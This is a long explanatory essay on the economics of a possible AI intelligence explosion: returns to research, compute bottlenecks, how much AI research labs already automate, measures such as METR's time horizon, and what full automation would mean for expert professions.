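Ord sees a similar danger in one of the most popular measures of AI progress, the time horizon from the evaluation group METR. It tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how many hours a person would need to do them. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. It also would not necessarily speed up research, because working longer without a mistake does not shorten each round of improvement.

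Switching to a logarithmic scale does not cause this problem, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment. But the choice of scale can affect whether growth counts as super-exponential, just as Elo ratings make exponential progress in chess look linear.

### Finite, and still too fast to follow

A computer always needs some time to make and test a change, which keeps machine intelligence from becoming infinite in an instant but does little to rule out a sudden explosion. If the delay in the formula from Li and colleagues were one day instead of three months, the total number of doublings would double about every two days. Software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold two days later and a trillionfold two days after that, unless it reached a limit first.

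This would require improvements that pass through the whole loop in a day. The explosion would probably take many months if every substantial improvement needs a new training run, but it might take weeks if developers, or the machines themselves, could keep making large gains by adjusting an already trained model. Today's loops show that small gains can come this quickly, but they don't show that large gains can continue.

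Even the slower version would be hard for institutions to keep up with. If a parliament took a year to pass a law while software became twice as good every month, the software would be about 4,000 times as good by the time the law passed.

Outsiders could not easily tell which course they were on. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity. Near the borderline, tiny differences decide the outcome, but measurements of AI capability are rough. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and the reinforcement learning that follows them. Regulators could then see whether rounds were shrinking from months to weeks, even without agreement on how intelligent the resulting systems were.

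## Whether research effort keeps paying off

Shorter rounds of improvement help only if each round still finds something useful, and in most fields the same amount of research yields less over time. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues gathered evidence for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, maintaining the pace of progress took substantially more researchers because earlier ones had already made the easier discoveries.

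This does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers would multiply much faster than human ones. The United States took seven decades to increase its number of researchers 100-fold. Chan and colleagues point out that a company with fully automated research could do so in months or years, just by continuing to improve its software's efficiency at today's pace. Even then, progress would accelerate only if the returns to research effort, r, were above 1.

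Past progress gives some idea of r. If a field's research effort doubles every year and its technology also doubles, r is 1. If its technology quadruples instead, r is 2. Bloom and his colleagues measured effort in dollars, which buy equipment as well as people's time. In a software-driven explosion, labour would grow but the stock of chips would not, so the relevant r is lower than an estimate that counts every input.

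### Papers, payrolls and chess engines

The numbers in the 17-month example come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fizzle out.

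Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. This gives more weight to productive researchers, but it misses ideas from outside the field. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Their measure of progress is even cruder, because they had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

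They also tried a measure based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while AI software in general became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two thirds of the weight and staff one third, roughly in line with how the company divides its research budget. Expressed as continuous growth rates, those figures give

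r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is just below the threshold. This measure leaves out university research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r.

The best data come from computer chess, where ratings record how much programs have improved. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at 0.825 for the chess engine Stockfish. If a program improved itself only as productively as people have improved Stockfish, its progress would therefore slow. The researchers also found that dividing one growth rate by the other, as in the OpenAI calculation, probably overstates the returns substantially in chess. Results for other software were very different, with 90% intervals for r of 1.28 to 6.90 for programs that solve logical puzzles known as SAT problems, and 0.25 to 3.10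 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints.

### Testing the 17-month result

The 17-month example uses an average λ of 1.40, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes this assumption, and Ho and Whitfill call earlier estimates with λ above 1 unrealistic.

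Lowering λ alone would end the acceleration, but the data do not support changing λ without also changing β. When software and research effort both grow steadily, software grows r = λ/β times as fast as effort. A single average growth rate is therefore enough to estimate the ratio, but it provides very little information about λ or β alone. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 fits the data as well as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are too thin to estimate the two exponents well, but hope the ratio is more reliable.

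With r still at about 1.39, the difference between the exponents falls from 0.39 to 0.28. Each doubling of software quality then takes 82% as long as the one before, instead of 76%. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 12 doublings:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.82¹²) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 23 months

So the result still occurs, but about six months later and after the software has improved about ten times as much, as the next table shows. In every case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

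| λ | r | Progress is ten times as fast after | Software by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 17 months | 370 times as good |
| 1 | 1.9 | 14 months | 130 times |
| 1 | 1.39 | 23 months | 3,900 times |
| 1 | 1.2 | 37 months | 1 million times |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 44 months | 15 million times |

The value of r determines whether research accelerates, and λ strongly affects how quickly. The last two cases might never reach a tenfold speed-up, because the software would first have to become far more than 10,000 times as efficient as it is today, and 10,000 is the lower of the two limits forecasters have used. With r at 0.96, as in the OpenAI calculation, progress would slow from the start.

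### What the growth in compute may hide

All the estimates for AI come from years in which companies were also buying far more compute. Chan and colleagues warn that this probably inflates the estimates of r, because some software only helps at a large scale.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, describes a comparison between the transformer and an older design, the LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to do equally well. At 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10²³ calculations, the gain from the older design to a modern transformer would be more than 20,000-fold. People made the main discoveries once, but the measured benefit kept growing as companies trained larger models. This growth looks like a steady supply of new ideas in the historical record, but much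 of it would end if the stock of chips stopped growing.

The largest of these experiments used 10¹⁸ calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend 100,000 times beyond the data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may also have ended up with software that suits large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. Few people had a reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed number of chips, but millions of automated researchers would have one.

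Ho thinks most software progress may come from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A count of published papers misses nearly all of this effort, which is another reason r could be overstated. But if AI systems learned to produce the data themselves, better data might drive an explosion without many more chips.

The language-model estimates of r may also be too low. They assume that software becomes about three times as efficient each year, but Ho now thinks the figure is closer to ten. Using ten in the OpenAI calculation raises r from 0.96 to about 2. His 80% interval for the yearly gain runs from twofold to 50-fold, which would put r anywhere between 0.6 and 3.4. Uncertainty about the yearly gain is therefore enough to leave open whether r is above 1.

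Ho doubts there will be an intelligence explosion because he expects a lack of compute to hold it back. He still sees about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a single year.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

AI research needs people or machines to come up with ideas, and chips to test them. If better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for example through more careful experiments, economists call the two inputs substitutes. If each is of little use without more of the other, they are complements. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which is true of AI companies.

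They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, then when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses 2% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In their model, an automated workforce produces an explosion under these conditions:

| How compute and thinking combine | Condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips |
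|---|---|
| substitutes (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β, so r is above 1 |
| the borderline case (σ = 1) | r is above 1 even after multiplying it by the share of thinking in research |
| complements (σ below 1) | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is very demanding. If it held, human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

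They collected figures on wages, staff and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Their first model uses the quantity of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if it could replace researchers' work. This model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers' work are strong substitutes.

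Their other model counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. As those runs grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers cannot do without the experiments. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

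The same 27 observations therefore support an explosion in one model and rule it out in the other. The first model has better data, but its answer changes when the size of training runs is taken into account, which should not happen if the model is correct. The weakest figure is companies' research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and their second model depends on that number.

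Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute, while the press report implies about a quarter. A constant error would matter little because the calculation depends on changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

Even the borderline case makes an explosion less likely. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort, so a fixed stock of chips would cut r to a third of its value. Their central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Only the very top of the interval for language models would stay above 1.

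This correction may be too harsh, because better software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given kind, so neither input runs short. That argument fails if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. More efficient software would then make the biggest models better, but the chips could run no more experiments of that size than before.

Some evidence suggests that large experiments are necessary. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". However, automated researchers might become better at predicting the performance of large models from small ones, as OpenAI partly did for GPT-4.

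Even if chips hold research back, progress could speed up a great deal first. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through a formula in which compute and thinking are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. But if the two inputs have equal weight, the same formula limits the speed-up to a factor of two at σ = 0.5 and allows almost none when σ is near zero.

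### More loops, and crowded research

The estimates so far hold the number of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI improving several kinds of research at once. Advances in one kind speed up the others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a finite-time singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change this result, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

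This matters because growth could still accelerate even if r for software is below 1. In a simplified form of the model from Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the separate loops add up. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, which is too weak to accelerate growth on its own. Loops in which more capable AI earns money for more chips and data could add 0.4, which would bring the total above 1.

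Such an explosion would be slower than one driven by software alone, because it has to wait for construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Trammell's model limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. Adding loops doesn't remove this limit, and existing estimates of r can't show how quickly it would rise. He thinks a shortage of researchers mattered more in the past than the difficulty of dividing up the work, so there is little historical evidence about the limit. The estimates could still rule out an explosion, because his model, like the usual ones, predicts none on fixed inputs if AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown.

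Copies of one AI system would also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, perhaps more varied than human ones.

Newer models still treat these problems separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from those that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. This is more realistic than counting copies, but the model explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training prevents an intelligence explosion.

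### How close today's gains come

AI systems already help to improve their successors, so some feedback exists before full automation. To gauge its current strength, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the returns to research effort, the extra research that comes from a more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better software. If the product is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

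They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Increasing effective compute about 2.7-fold (a factor of e) adds roughly 6.5 points to the score. They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. A one-point improvement must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

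Actual gains have been smaller. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index. Engineers at the company reported that an even more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would be about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a more than ninefold gain.

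But the gap depends on r. If r were 1.39 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 11% per point. At 1.9, the central estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and the reported gains would already exceed it. If a shortage of chips lowered r to 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But the threshold could also rise if experiments, data or coordination start to limit progress.

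### The experiment that could settle it

In past data, the effects of more researchers, more chips, better data and harder problems are mixed together because they all changed at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour as well. This would be expensive with human teams, so they suggest using AI agents instead, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with double the staff, double the compute or double both.

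Trammell's test of increasingly large groups of agents fits into the same design. A company could ask teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents to train a small language model more efficiently, and give some teams of each size ten times as much compute as the others. If the larger teams made much more progress on the same compute, extra agents could substitute for extra compute, at least on that scale. If teams made more progress only with more compute, the pessimistic model from Whitfill and Wu would look right. If a tenfold increase in both agents and compute barely helped, the agents would mostly be duplicating each other's work. Repeating the contest with the winning software as the starting point would show how quickly ideas get harder to find.

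Even a clear answer might apply only to small models. Someone would have to test whether the agents' discoveries still worked in a frontier training run, and only a few companies have enough compute for that. Partly for this reason, Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone will settle the debate. The same companies could narrow the uncertainty now by publishing how they divide their research budgets. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of those budgets spent on running AI researchers.

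## How much AI research machines already do

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to report how much research work their own systems do. Most of their figures count activity, such as lines of code or completed tasks. These figures show how much of the researchers' work machines have taken over, but they don't measure whether AI is improving faster as a result.

### Code and supervision at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code staff merged into its shared software in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

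The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It leaves out scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders have estimated the share at 90% or more when those are included. People typed only some of the remaining lines, because other programs generated the rest.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but nobody had planned to do it, so the project didn't free up four years for research.

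In September, Anthropic tried to measure work instead of code in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Chan and colleagues report its estimate that the share of AI research and development Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Claude took part in more than 90% of the work in some way, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). But Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports that it was not yet fully autonomous at any of the tasks the company examined.

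A modest improvement in Claude's research ability could have raised the figure from 1% to 26% in five months if it made the model reliable enough for staff to stop checking every step. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as high-level supervision. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the staff worked.

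Running time is a poor measure of results, since an agent can work all night and fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, therefore also estimates how often the agents succeeded. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

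According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from changes in the tasks that researchers hand over. Such changes could push the success rate up, if researchers learn what the agents do well and give them more of it, or down, if they come to trust the agents with harder tasks.

The average also combines very different rates for different kinds of work. The rates below come from OpenAI's report and two news accounts of it: Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

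| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| monitoring training runs | 79% |
| answering technical questions | 72% |
| communication | 69% |
| analysis | 58% |
| infrastructure | 43% |
| launching training runs | 35% |
| building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| writing code that serves models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run mostly means watching for signs of trouble and reporting them. Serving code runs a finished model, which may be split across many chips, and a small mistake can make the model run slowly or give wrong outputs. AI agents are still weak at writing this code, a step that matters a great deal for a software-driven intelligence explosion because better serving code lets the same chips run more copies of a model.

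### Choosing what to try

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) uses eight open-ended AI research tasks to test research taste, the skill that Lifland expects to drive a very fast explosion. The system tested designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments every time, so coding skill should not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each task as the standard.

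Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best experts' attempts, so it needed about 43% as much compute for comparable results. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace was steady, the best models that December were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

This is the strongest evidence so far that machines can learn research taste, and it is good news for anyone hoping to get around a chip shortage. But the test covers eight tasks that people chose, and a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

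Anthropic ran its own test on smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore useful for catching people's mistakes, but its judgement was not better than theirs overall.

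Agents do better when they can check their own progress. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Its researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

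An automated research pipeline published in *Nature* in March 2026 also carried out all the steps of producing a paper. It came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results, and one of its papers passed peer review. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept because the paper was accepted at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, not at the main conference. Workshops are side meetings where researchers often present early work, and their reviewers usually have lower standards. The pipeline showed that one system can connect all the steps, but not that the results were important enough for other researchers to build on.

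### How long a task can be

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how METR calculates the time horizon, its measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR times people on a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the time people need increases. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

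A horizon of 12 hours means a system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean the system works for 12 hours or is reliable on tasks of that length. The tasks at which a system succeeds 80% of the time are much shorter, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that this 80% horizon is a better guide to how much work people can hand over without checking.

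Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, where it used to double every seven.

METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. It put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, which it said was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Its January 2026 update had already more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. Extending the scale to month-long projects would be difficult, because timing one person on each of 40 such projects would take more than three years of expert work. Companies have released stronger models since Mythos Preview, so readers could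 easily mistake the limit of the test for a pause in progress.

### Why a share of the work is not a rate of progress

Critics of the explosion argument point out that any work that machines can't do limits how fast research can go. If machines did 90 days of a 100-day project instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could go at most ten times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If machines take over a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

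1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that machines take over | Overall speed-up if they do it 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if they do it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If the 26% of research that Claude does with little supervision had taken 26% of researchers' time, doing it instantly would speed up research by only about a third. The remaining tasks matter more as automation advances. Going from 90% to 99% automation covers only another 9% of the work, but raises the maximum speed-up from ten times to a hundred. The share of automated work could therefore grow steadily while the possible speed-up rose very quickly.

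The same law makes it hard to interpret the growth in code. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can raise the amount of code only so far. If that other work takes half of an engineer's time, the amount can at most double. An eightfold increase means that the bottleneck is less strict than that, or that much of the new code is less valuable. Code review is one such bottleneck at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

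These limits apply only if the work stays the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research could exceed them if AI also chose better experiments.

### Are the models improving faster?

Researchers give widely varying estimates of how much AI helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates, from informal polls and interviews, were double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before.

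OpenAI instead asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough because a team that loses colleagues loses more than their hours, but people probably answer more soberly when they have to consider giving something up.

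In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps. METR had also tried to measure AI's effect in a controlled experiment, but it reported in February that the results had become unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part. They didn't want to work without AI.

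Even a correct productivity figure would not show how much faster the models improve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if research staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it was seeing, or about 40-fold.

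In November, METR published the best outside evidence on this question. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased Anthropic models, along with data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that the models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's help would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, and other changes for about 0.2.

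The estimate has weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI tends to improve fastest. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this criticism but argued that publishing the details would help others to go faster.

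OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. According to iXBT, the company's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two measurements start at different dates and use different versions of the index.

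Judging by these figures, AI has probably sped up progress somewhat, perhaps doubling its pace at one company. The speedup appears far smaller than the increase people perceive in their own productivity. Whether a gain of this size can sustain itself depends on the returns to research effort.

### What still needs people

OpenAI sorts research work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, its staff increased their use of agents in all six, but high-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents wrote. Even when the work was well defined, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention.

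People also came up with most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers on the main training run described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

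Some of the remaining work is still too hard for machines. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Other work stays with people for reasons other than ability. A company's leaders decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and they could keep doing so even if a machine were better at it.

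One OpenAI researcher thought people still had the better ideas but had no confidence that this would last. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How anyone would know

The share of code written by AI can't show that research is fully automated, because it could reach 100% while people still made every important decision. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost and without their help. A company might still employ researchers after that point because of regulation or habit, so staff numbers wouldn't show full automation either.

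A better sign would be the share of technical advances that AI produces from first idea to final check. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report this share, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring it. Someone would have to trace the source of each improvement in a new model, as OpenAI began to do in its interviews. If agents proposed, tested and selected nearly all of the improvements, and people's corrections no longer made the results better, little of the research would be left to automate.

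A direct comparison would be more convincing. A company could give a team of researchers with agents and a group of agents working alone the same starting model, chips and three months, then compare the models they produced. If the agents alone did as well, people would no longer be adding anything the tests could measure. The comparison would have to include choosing what to work on, because that is the part of the work people now do best.

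Companies have also set thresholds meant to give earlier warning. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside reviewers with access to private data can therefore disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold, so relying on the company's word alone is risky.

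The results of AI research are harder to dispute than how much of the work machines do. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, did the same for Anthropic in December. If the loss began to fall much faster without a matching increase in compute, research would have sped up, whether people or machines were doing it. But pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it would not show an acceleration there.

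## Whether experts would still have work worth doing

A machine that could do everything an AI researcher does could probably soon do most other intellectual work. Since the 1950s, people have disagreed about whether that would leave scientists, lawyers and translators with anything worthwhile to do. They often have different losses in mind. A profession gives people an income, standing among colleagues who can judge their work, and a sense that the work matters, and an expert could lose one of these but keep the others.

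### What the early writers expected

Good (1959) predicted that nobody would need to work, but he did not say that nobody would work, or how people would live without wages. He paid more attention to the speed of the change. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so the world would go almost directly from having no very good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

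In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 radio lecture, Turing predicted "great opposition" from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence "up to the standard set by the machines". Another printed version of the lecture, quoted in *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), adds that they would be busy trying to understand what the machines were saying.

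But in the same passage, Turing expects the machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control, so the intellectuals would be working at something they were bound to fail at. He also doesn't mention who would pay them. Gonçalves reads the passage as satire, aimed at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines would make intellectual work mechanical and that intellectuals would lose their standing and become ordinary people.

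Vinge expected the approach of the singularity to bring the "true technological unemployment" that people had long predicted. He thought science-fiction writers had already felt the first effects. Those who tried to predict carefully what technology would do ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after human beings. The expectation of superhuman machines made these writers doubt that they could still do what they were good at, even though no machine had taken their jobs.

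### Mathematicians who expect to lose their field

Mathematics, where AI already rivals experts, is the best place to test these predictions today. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* quotes MIT mathematician Drew Sutherland, who suspects that mathematicians are "the canaries in the coal mine" for other fields.

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he says he is "quite confident" that AI will very soon become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

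Several of Tsimerman's colleagues expect AI to remain weak at building theories, which means inventing new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman is sceptical. He points out that people first said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that one that could win competitions would never do research. This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what machines will never do, though it doesn't show when they will learn to build theories. Tsimerman doesn't expect mathematics to disappear, and he told students to keep learning, but he said he didn't think the profession would exist in its present form.

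In August, Tsimerman helped to organise a meeting of about 40 people on the future of mathematics at OpenAI's offices. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that institutions have little reason to employ human experts, and human expertise dies out. Litt thinks this is unlikely. But it could happen without a singularity, since machines would only have to be good and cheap enough for universities and governments to stop paying people.

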